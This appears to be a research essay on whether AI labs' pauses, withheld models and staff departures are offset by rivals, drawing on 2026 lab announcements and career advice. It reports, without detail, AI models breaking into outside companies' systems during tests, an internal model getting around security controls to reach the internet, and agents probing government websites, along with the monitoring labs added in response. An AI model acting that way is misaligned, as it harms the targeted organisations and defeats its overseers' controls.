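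On balance, the data are consistent with upheavals moving capability work between labs while the whole field grows, but they do not prove that the moves cause the growth. Labs were hiring heavily because investors and customers were giving them money, and they would probably have drawn in thousands of newcomers even if nobody had left a lab. Only the new companies plausibly brought in money that would not otherwise have arrived.

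### People who leave the field

The cases above have a selection problem. A researcher who moves from Google to OpenAI makes the news, while one who becomes a schoolteacher usually doesn't. If we relied only on the press, we would conclude that almost everyone who leaves a lab keeps doing the same work.

The press misses most departures. At an attrition rate of 18% a year, a company with 4,500 employees would lose about 540 people in eight months. Business Insider counted 12 departures from OpenAI in the first eight months of 2026, about 2% of that number. The true rate may be higher or lower, since the 18% is based on people hired several years ago, but the 12 would not be a representative sample at any plausible rate.

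Some people who leave do stop capability work. Paul Christiano, who took part in the debate about threshold hiring, left OpenAI in 2021, founded a research group that METR grew out of, and joined the US government's AI safety institute in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Jacob Coxon left the industry in September 2026. We know about these three because they are prominent in discussions of AI risk.

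Workforce data have a milder version of the same problem. Companies such as Zeki and SignalFire rely on public profiles, which people update when they start a new job they are proud of. Someone who stops working, or moves to a government post that bars publicity, may keep an old profile for years and appear never to have left. If that is common, the data understate both how many people leave and how many of them abandon AI.

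The opposite error can also occur. Some labs use what Fortune (2025) calls strict noncompetes to make departing researchers wait months before joining a competitor, so a person who seems to have left the industry may only be waiting. Other researchers return after a real break. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, started an AI education company and then joined Anthropic's pretraining team, according to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*.

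People who leave a lab over ethical objections do not always leave the field. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and consumer hardware at OpenAI, resigned because the company had agreed to work with the US military without clear safeguards, and then joined Anthropic. Her resignation was a protest against one lab, and because she moved to another, the amount of work in the field stayed about the same.

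The estimate depends heavily on the people missing from the data. Suppose 100 researchers leave a lab and 85 continue their work elsewhere. If others make up for a fifth of the work of the 15 who stop, the field loses the work of 12 people. An observer who sees only the 85 would estimate no loss. The loss would be greater than the work of 12 people if the 15 include leaders whose teams then fall apart.

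The labs could measure this much better than outsiders can, because they know who has left, and many former employees hold shares or agreements that keep them in contact with the lab. A lab could follow everyone who resigned in one year, including those with no public profile, and report how many were still doing capability work two years later. None of the leading labs publishes such a figure.

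## What rival labs did when one lab held back

A lab that holds back on purpose keeps its staff and money, unlike a lab that loses either in an upheaval, so its rivals gain mainly time and customers. Those rivals may also decide to slow down. Several labs have held something back since 2019, and most of the clearest cases date from 2026.

### How far apart the labs are

A rival can replace what a leading lab withholds only if it can build something about as good. Past releases give a rough idea of how long that takes.

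| Leading model | What it did first | First rival to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Beat earlier models on a wide range of exams and tasks | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | About a year |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | Worked through problems at length before answering | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About four months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Took over a simulated company network in a UK government test | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Under three weeks |

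These three prominent cases aren't a full record, and people disagree about what counts as a match. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026, a little above the OpenAI and Google models mentioned earlier. Meta spent heavily, but its Muse Wonder scored only 44, so spending doesn't guarantee that a company can step in for the leaders.

Chinese labs are further behind. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that their best models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the American labs are usually within a few months of each other and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than a year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

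If the leading lab stops and no rival changes its plans, the world's most advanced model arrives later by the length of the stop or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. A lab with a three-month lead that stops for six weeks delays the frontier by six weeks. If its lead is only two weeks, it delays the frontier by two weeks and falls a month behind. A lab in second place delays the frontier only if stopping slows other labs that learn from it.

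Estimates of the lead based on public tests can be wrong, because the tests cover only the models that labs let outsiders use. A lab that looks two months behind may have a better model that it hasn't released.

Some labs also catch up faster by training their models on a stronger model's answers, which is known as distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal. If so, the displacement rate for restraint by American labs could be negative in China even if it is positive among American labs.

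### GPT-2 and the chatbots that came before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several convincing paragraphs at a time. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

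They could do this because OpenAI had published its method. The staged release kept a model of that size from the public for about six months, rather than the nine OpenAI took to release its own. The delay did not slow OpenAI's research, and GPT-3 followed in 2020.

Google held back its chatbots for longer. It described one, Meena, in January 2020 and another, LaMDA, in May 2021, but let only small groups try them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. No competitor released a comparable chatbot until OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Both companies then stopped holding back, and by late March 2023 the public could use Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

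If releasing LaMDA would have set off the same rush of investment as ChatGPT, Google's caution delayed the rush by 18 months. That is an upper limit, since LaMDA might have impressed people less, but it is much longer than the "no difference" version of the replaceability argument implies.

While Google and Anthropic were holding back, OpenAI sped up. The New York Times reported in 2023 that its leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they worried that another company would launch a chatbot first. They could not tell how long their rivals meant to wait. A lab has no reason to slow down in response to restraint that it doesn't know about or doesn't expect to last.

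### A dropped pledge, a lost contract and a withheld model

Anthropic's original safety policy promised that the company would stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would favor less careful rivals (The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026)). According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company now promises to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling risks.

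Anthropic never announced a halt under the old promise, so nobody learned how rivals would have responded to one. But since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's safety requirements can therefore depend on what rivals do, in the same direction as in *Racing to the Precipice*, where less care by one team leads to less care by another.

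Later in the year, Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer and postponed a new model in November, though no promise required it to do either. These decisions did not follow from the change, so a lab's written commitments may be a poor guide to how much it will hold back.

A clearer case of displacement came the same month. According to Fudan University, Claude was the first frontier model that the US government cleared for its classified networks, and Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not agree, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

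Altman said OpenAI's agreement contained much the same two limits, though critics doubted this. Either way, the Pentagon did not have to go without a frontier model for long, though it needed time to switch and Trump allowed up to six months. The displacement rate for this contract was probably close to 1.

The loss hardly affected the pace of AI. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and $200 million is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also gained from the quarrel, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States that weekend. An employee who objects to a particular military use can learn from this case that another lab will probably provide it. But the case gives almost no evidence about whether rivals would speed up their research if Anthropic slowed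 its own.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations, to let them repair their software before attackers had similar tools. A week later OpenAI offered vetted security specialists a version of GPT-5.4 adapted to the same work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could also take over the test network that Mythos Preview had been the first to take over.

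OpenAI must have done nearly all the work on GPT-5.5 before it heard about Mythos Preview, because a lab can't pretrain, refine and test a frontier model in 16 days. So it didn't build the model to fill the gap Anthropic left. Anthropic kept its own version out of attackers' hands for a time, though for less time because a rival had already been working on the same problem. Open-weight models later reached a similar level. In October, Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which implied that anyone could by then download a model roughly as capable in that area as the best closed models of March or April.

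Anthropic did not slow its research either. Its staff went on using Mythos Preview, and the Redwood Research critique mentioned earlier is about their gains from it. A lab that withholds a release gives up sales and stops rivals from copying the model's answers, but its next model still arrives on schedule. Withholding may be worth a great deal to someone worried about hackers, but it achieves much less for someone worried about how soon AI becomes uncontrollable, and it may even shift computing power from serving customers to research.

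### Training pauses in the summer and fall of 2026

Labs went further after their models broke into outside computer systems during tests. The best documented pause is OpenAI's. In July some of its models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August 18, lists what the company did next:

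- It stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then allowed each kind of work to resume separately.
- It paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones.
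- It made monitoring compulsory for its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests.

The pause covered a narrow part of OpenAI, and product work and most research continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. By September 11 the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking ability had helped prompt the pause, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

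The monitoring may set OpenAI back by more time than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If that applied to all of a lab's research, the lab would have a sixth fewer chips for experiments. With the earlier weight of 0.45 on compute, algorithms would improve about 8% more slowly, and the lab would lose about 19 days of progress a year. The true loss is smaller, since monitoring covers only some of the research. But it recurs every year, and rivals may never notice it.

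Anthropic revealed its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI's statement. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July, one of them in a test conducted by the UK AI Security Institute (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Like OpenAI, it also built a tool that automatically blocks suspicious actions.

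Two leading competitors had therefore slowed down in the same summer. Each had had its own break-in, which was reason enough to stop and make repairs, though some people in the industry credited a public letter in which employees of several labs had asked for a way to slow AI down. Anthropic disclosed its pause after OpenAI had paused, so OpenAI could hardly have been responding to it. Nolan counts Anthropic as only the second leading lab to pause, so Google and Meta had announced nothing similar by early September. Yet Meta's model had also broken into another company during a test. If fear of the shared danger had spread from lab to lab, as in Gan's model, all four should have slowed.

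Siddiqui reports that Altman told employees in September he was considering a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement might be hard to reach. On September 25 OpenAI, acting on its own, paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. It promised to resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and expected to pause again (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

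Three days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12, and Google published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon the next day. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Customers therefore waited about a month longer than planned for OpenAI's next model, and could try new ones from competitors in the meantime. The training pause and the canceled release came in the same week but have different effects. OpenAI lost some sales and reputation by canceling the release, but it could still use what it had learned from GPT-6.1 to build GPT-6.2. Pausing training delays whatever would have come after it, unless the lab can use the time for equally productive research.

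### Anthropic's delay from November to January

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing a three-step plan. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

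On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed rules for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the labs are.

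News reports differed on what Anthropic was pausing. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that it was the general release of new advanced models, while Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, wrote that it was development. The passage itself is about when pretraining starts. Anthropic still sells its current models and can keep experimenting until January.

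The delay may therefore achieve little by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. His median estimate was two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six-week delay, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Researchers keep finding better algorithms during the delay, so the AI model that starts training in January will be better than the one that would have started in November.

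Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Lifland estimates that, if the rule stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei wants legislators to impose on every lab, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months.

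| Step | What it slows | Estimated delay to dangerous or fully automated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | One training run | Two to three days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Each new model's use in research | About two to four weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, kept up throughout | Each new model's use in research | About two to five months |

The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the leading lab in the model maintains them as long as progress is rapid. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, so its 14-day wait could achieve far less than estimated.

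According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety and security projects. If a quarter of its roughly 5,300 employees do research, those 100 are about 7.5% of its researchers. With the earlier weight of 0.55 on labor, moving them slows AI progress at the company by about 2.8%, or ten days over a year, if Anthropic hires nobody to replace them. The actual delay is probably shorter because Anthropic is hiring quickly. But by this rough calculation, the transfers could slow Anthropic more than the delayed training run does.

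Some readers doubted that the delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose such a trick now that Amodei had made such a public statement. Anthropic could address the doubt by publishing how it used its chips in November and December. If it used them for experiments on better algorithms, the delay might have sped up part of its capability work.

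### Whether rivals copy restraint

Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can improve other labs by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his essay, he describes this happening through recruitment. When candidates accept an offer from Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

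If he is right, rivals respond to restraint by becoming more careful, and the displacement rate is lower than competition for customers would suggest. But his example fits safety practices better than release speed. A lab can copy a testing procedure at little expense to attract a job candidate, but it risks losing customers to other labs if it copies a six-week delay.

Amodei also concedes that the strategy works better for a lab in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an argument against the strategy. He argues that by competing for the lead, Anthropic induces other labs to copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate, and to race toward superintelligence. He adds that a lab in second place can still set an example. Amodei accepts this in a footnote but thinks the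 example is then less powerful. His concession about accelerating the field is unusual for the head of a leading lab because it implies that rivals would have less reason to hurry if Anthropic were absent.

OpenAI delayed training its next flagship model in September, two months before Anthropic announced its own delay, so OpenAI can't have been copying Anthropic. According to Lotz, OpenAI delayed because an internal model had got around security controls to reach the internet. On November 30, within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Deutscher, they also wrote that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with that model. Anthropic may have found it easier to wait because OpenAI was waiting too, but Amodei gave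 safety as the reason.

RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, reconstructed why a lab might want to slow down only together with its rivals. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if they build the technology quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, and the sensible speed is no faster than necessary to keep up. The numbers are his illustrations, not the company's estimates. The 60% figure depends on the other labs going just as fast without Anthropic. If they slowed down enough to raise it to 80%, stopping alone would not make a good outcome less likely.

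Lotz notes that both companies acknowledge slowing down would hurt them competitively. Investors did not seem alarmed, since ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. This is weak evidence because the company had been public for less than two weeks and its share price was volatile, but if investors had expected it to lose a lot of business to OpenAI, the price should have fallen.

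### Discoveries that two labs announced together

The labs' discoveries also show how close they are to one another. If two labs regularly reach the same result in the same week, the world loses little when one of them withholds its findings.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released one later the same day. AI systems wrote both, and both come in a form that a computer can check. At least three histories would fit these facts:

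- **Two finished proofs.** Both labs had already proved the result, and OpenAI published when it saw that Anthropic had. Charles Darwin did something similar in 1858, when a letter from Alfred Russel Wallace led him to publish a theory he had worked on for two decades.
- **One lab prompting the other.** OpenAI heard that a proof was possible, perhaps through a rumor some days earlier, and set its own model to work on the problem.
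- **A shared starting point.** Some earlier result made the problem easier, and both labs' models were good enough to exploit it at about the same time.

The second history is more plausible than it would be with human mathematicians. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture and produced a computer-checked version the next day. A lab with a model like that could respond to a rumor within a week.

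Suppose Anthropic had never worked on the problem. If OpenAI already had its proof, the world would have learned the result at most slightly later. If OpenAI started because of Anthropic, the result might have waited until somebody else thought of trying, which could have taken months. Either way, OpenAI's model was evidently capable of the proof, so the gap in ability between the two labs was small, though they may have differed more in what they chose to work on. Dated records of when each model started on the problem would settle which case is true, and two proofs with the same central idea would make independent work less likely.

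The cryptographic discoveries are better evidence of independence in one respect, because the companies say they made them separately and neither had an obvious reason to share the credit. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The shared date is not evidence either way, since they arranged the announcement together.

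But the companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses or different ones in the same area. Both were also testing their models' hacking abilities, and cryptography is a natural place to look for weaknesses. Google DeepMind had announced weaknesses in an older encryption standard a month earlier, after a few weeks' work by its AI agents and human experts.

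The labs are withholding their methods, which is itself an example of restraint, but this can protect the public only until someone else finds the same thing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December against slowing such research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The leading labs are closely matched, which supports her premise. It also gives them a good reason to withhold the details, since a delay of even a few months would let banks and governments switch to newer standards unaffected by the weaknesses.

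Simultaneous discoveries attract attention, which makes them look more common than they are. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6 with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and no rival released a matching set. No rival matched its proof of the local smoothing conjecture either. Rivals may have been unable to do the same work, or they may have used their computing power for something else. A fair estimate of how common simultaneous discoveries are would count how many of each lab's major results over a year were reached by another lab within, say, a month.

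### Why a launch after a delay does not prove displacement

The rival launch that soon follows whenever a lab holds back would usually have happened anyway, though commentators conclude from it that restraint was pointless. If four rivals each released an important model every four months on average, at random times, they would release about 1.4 models between them in a six-week period, with about a 75% chance of at least one release. The number of launches after a lab announces that it is holding back is therefore informative only if it is higher than usual.

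An extra launch by a rival during a pause would not be enough to show that the rival had replaced the paused lab's work. Meta released Muse Wonder 17 days after OpenAI paused its training in September, but had been working on it long before. A rival can release a finished model a few weeks early to win customers during the leader's pause. That shifts sales in the short term but may not affect how capable AI is the following year.

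Announcement dates help distinguish rivals' responses to a delay from what they were already doing. Anthropic was supposed to start pretraining in November but did not announce the delay until November 30. Unless the news leaked, nothing OpenAI or Google did before then could have been a response to it. If their research was already speeding up in October and November, the same trend in December is not displacement.

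Signs of displacement, such as new chip contracts and training runs, would be most convincing if researchers could check them against rivals' plans from before the announcement. Researchers could also compare rivals by how much they stood to gain. If restraint at Anthropic causes displacement, companies that sell coding tools to the same customers should speed up more than companies that don't, and rivals should respond more to a long delay than to a short one.

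Outsiders can't currently see labs' training schedules, but embedded evaluators might. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry. Evaluators at several labs could record when each training run was due to start and whether managers changed the date after hearing about a competitor. They would have to keep the details secret and publish only how much the dates changed.

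OpenAI is a poor subject for this comparison because it was already holding back its own next flagship model. Google and Meta are better subjects because neither had announced a comparable delay. But if Anthropic's delay shifted their release dates by only two or three days, no comparison of those dates could detect the shift.

As of December 5, 2026, the outcome of the delay is unknown. Pretraining has not started, and Amodei has said he could postpone it again if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). Rivals have had five days to respond, too little time to order chips, let alone train a model. The earliest useful evidence will come from the training runs that Google, Meta and OpenAI start in the first months of 2027.

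## What lab employees and career advisers say about replaceability

Employees of an AI lab know why they keep working there, but neither they nor their career advisers can see what rivals would do if the lab stopped. Employees' statements are therefore good evidence about their motives but weak evidence about replacement and displacement rates.

### A request to slow everyone at once

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow all of them together.

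Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that the statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, and the count later passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao, so some of the people who set the labs' pace were saying that competition keeps them from slowing down.

Signing required little sacrifice, because the signatories asked for tools without promising to use any. They were also a minority. Even if the first 1,171 had all worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have made up less than 9% of the two companies' staff that fall.

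The signatories' claim about pressure is easy to confuse with the rivals claim, but it could be true at a displacement rate of 0. A lab that pauses alone may lose customers, recruits and investors even if its rivals do no more research than they had already planned, and its managers would then feel intense pressure not to pause.

Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." By the end of September, OpenAI had paused some of its training twice and Anthropic once, without any agreement between them. Neither stopped altogether, but insiders can evidently underestimate how much training a lab will pause on its own.

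John Schulman signed the statement because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate. Google and OpenAI employees had tried something similar in February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In their open letter, excerpted by the blogger Reece (2026), they accused the government of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They argued that this would fail if employees knew where their counterparts stood. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon anyway, so knowing that staff at other labs agree is not enough when executives decide.

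### Coxon's question and the replies

When Coxon resigned on September 8, he wrote about why people who fear AI keep building it. He said many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how much is at stake, while those at Anthropic have but believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk." He ended by asking lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

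He questions the assumption that a researcher can only take part or step aside while everything else stays the same, without denying that the work will continue if one person leaves. Someone who campaigns for an agreement between the labs is trying to change the conditions that make the work seem inevitable. Coxon thought such agreements had become more realistic since the Hugging Face break-in, at least among American labs.

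He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so his evidence about the company was limited. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that racing would eventually force it to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

Several people who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon said. According to The Next Web, Evan Hubinger added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that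 AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, as the blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob*.

Coxon and Hubinger have similar beliefs about the danger and the race, yet one resigned and the other stayed. Their choices can't show whether rivals would replace a lab's work.

Marks mentions two motives, commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, and only the second relies on replaceability. A lab driven by commercial pressure would have reason to continue even if it knew that nobody else would do the work. The motives are hard to separate from inside a lab, because anyone who wants the revenue also benefits from believing that a worse company would otherwise earn it.

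### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that working at Anthropic encourages this belief. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and resigned about three months before publishing the letter on November 26. Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere, and describes how their premise can lead somewhere they did not intend:

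1. Employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead therefore seems altruistic.
3. Compromises on safety become easier to justify if they prevent the company from falling behind.
4. Thinking better of competitors becomes uncomfortable, because it weakens the case for Anthropic's own speed.

Zarkesh cites Anthropic's change in strategy as evidence. The company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. That history is consistent with the argument, but Anthropic could also have changed its mind because it learned more about AI or its rivals.

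Zarkesh says that the extent of this motivated reasoning became clear only after leaving and having hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. Those conversations may have corrected one bias but could also have introduced another, since people who resign have their own reasons to conclude that they were right to go. Zarkesh does credit Anthropic in the letter with real sacrifices, including its delayed training run, which counts against the idea that the company never risks its position.

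Zarkesh believes Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier, giving Chinese labs better models to distill, and making OpenAI and Google concentrate on self-improving AI. If so, rivals would have done less without Anthropic, which would put the displacement rate for its work below 0. Zarkesh offers no measurements, and Google and OpenAI were also competing with each other.

Employees can at least observe how their own lab reacts to others. Coxon, Marks and Zarkesh all describe labs that hurry for fear of being overtaken. If that fear drives their pace, a slower rival should let them slow down too, which counts against the "no difference" version of the argument. But a lab that wants to win above all else might continue at full speed, and we can't tell from the testimony which labs would do this.

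### What 80,000 Hours found and now advises

80,000 Hours tried to learn what experts think about taking capability jobs. For *Anonymous advice*, which dates from 2022, it approached 22 people whom it considered especially well informed and knew to hold a range of views. It asked whether someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI should be open to roles that advance capabilities. Eleven people answered. Their answers can be sorted roughly as follows:

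- **Three were broadly in favor**, mainly because of the skills and influence a person gains.
- **Four thought it depended**, for example on the kind of research, on whether the lab publishes it, or on whether the person can build trust between labs.
- **Four were opposed or skeptical by default.** One thought that capability work hastens human extinction, and that this outweighs benefits such as influence over colleagues.

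One of those in favor pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only 1/6,000. Another called the marginal impact of an engineer or researcher "usually small." Both claims are about the size of a contribution, which is a separate question from whether somebody else would do the work. A contribution can be small even if nobody else would make it, as with the engineer's six hours of delay.

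One opponent replied, in effect, that the average is misleading because top researchers account for a large part of total progress. This fits the wide gap between ordinary and top researchers in the earlier estimates. Other opponents worried about publication, because a capability advance that one lab publishes also helps every other lab.

The split is not an estimate of expert opinion, since 80,000 Hours chose people for their variety and half of them did not reply. Those who replied also wrote before AI systems did much of the labs' research.

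In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which it updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours writes that the replaceability argument "isn't that strong." It gives three reasons about effects:

- **The offer is evidence.** A lab that chooses you probably expects you to do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful.
- **Labs seem short of talent.** High salaries and fast hiring suggest that an extra worker increases the amount of work done.
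- **Replaceability is hard to model.** 80,000 Hours thinks it is usually too uncertain to be an important factor.

High pay is better evidence of a shortage of star researchers than of ordinary engineers, many of whom may be competing for the jobs. The replacement rate is hard to model but still worth estimating, because even rough estimates are enough to reject a rate of exactly 1, which the "no difference" version of the argument requires. 80,000 Hours adds that there is a strong moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it.

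80,000 Hours recommends some lab jobs in safety, security and governance. It advises against most others, including sales, fundraising and general research, unless the candidate trusts the company to be a force for good. In the article, it discloses a possible conflict of interest, as a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

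### The argument over safety jobs

Some critics think even the safety jobs are harmful. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen gives four reasons:

- Safety methods cannot keep up with the growing complexity of the models.
- Safety research helps labs build and sell more useful systems.
- Under competitive pressure, managers can move safety staff to other work.
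- A visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers and reassure lawmakers and customers.

80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that even a lab job outside safety can be the best step for some of its readers. But it has heard of labs encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try other roles, which gives some support to Ellen's worry about managers.

A commenter objected that if you turn down a safety job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it. The commenter argued that the lab will still use its safety team for publicity, but will have one fewer person warning colleagues about the danger. The commenter said the same applies to capability jobs, because colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried safety researcher.

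For a safety job, the disagreement is mainly about whether the work does any good. A weaker replacement is a loss if it does, but an improvement if Ellen is right that the work does harm. For a capability job, the commenter assumes that the replacement would do the work "just about as well," ignoring the gap in quality between the first choice and the runner-up.

Ellen, answering a similar question, said that one person's decision is the wrong thing to examine. If 80,000 Hours and similar organizations stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community would see the work differently. That could lower the replacement rate, as a small example shows. Suppose a lab has four posts and eight applicants, who would produce 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units of progress a year. It hires the top four. If only the fourth refuses, the lab hires the fifth and loses one unit, a replacement rate of 6/7, or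 0.86. If the top three have already refused, the lab has hired the fifth, sixth and seventh. When the fourth also refuses, the lab hires the eighth and loses four units, a rate of 3/7, or 0.43.

A calculation that is right for one applicant can mislead an adviser who influences hundreds. The expert who used the 1/6,000 figure similarly said the argument did not apply to big actors such as major labs and funders.

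### Influence that a vacancy count misses

A replacement may write as much code as the person who left but not raise the same objections. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports several cases in which researchers seem to have changed company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized in public. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

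Employees are not neutral judges of their own influence. OpenAI told Curi that it bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology, and sources close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and safety incidents. The Brockman case is the most persuasive evidence of employee influence, because the researchers had specifically criticized that group and the donation then did not happen.

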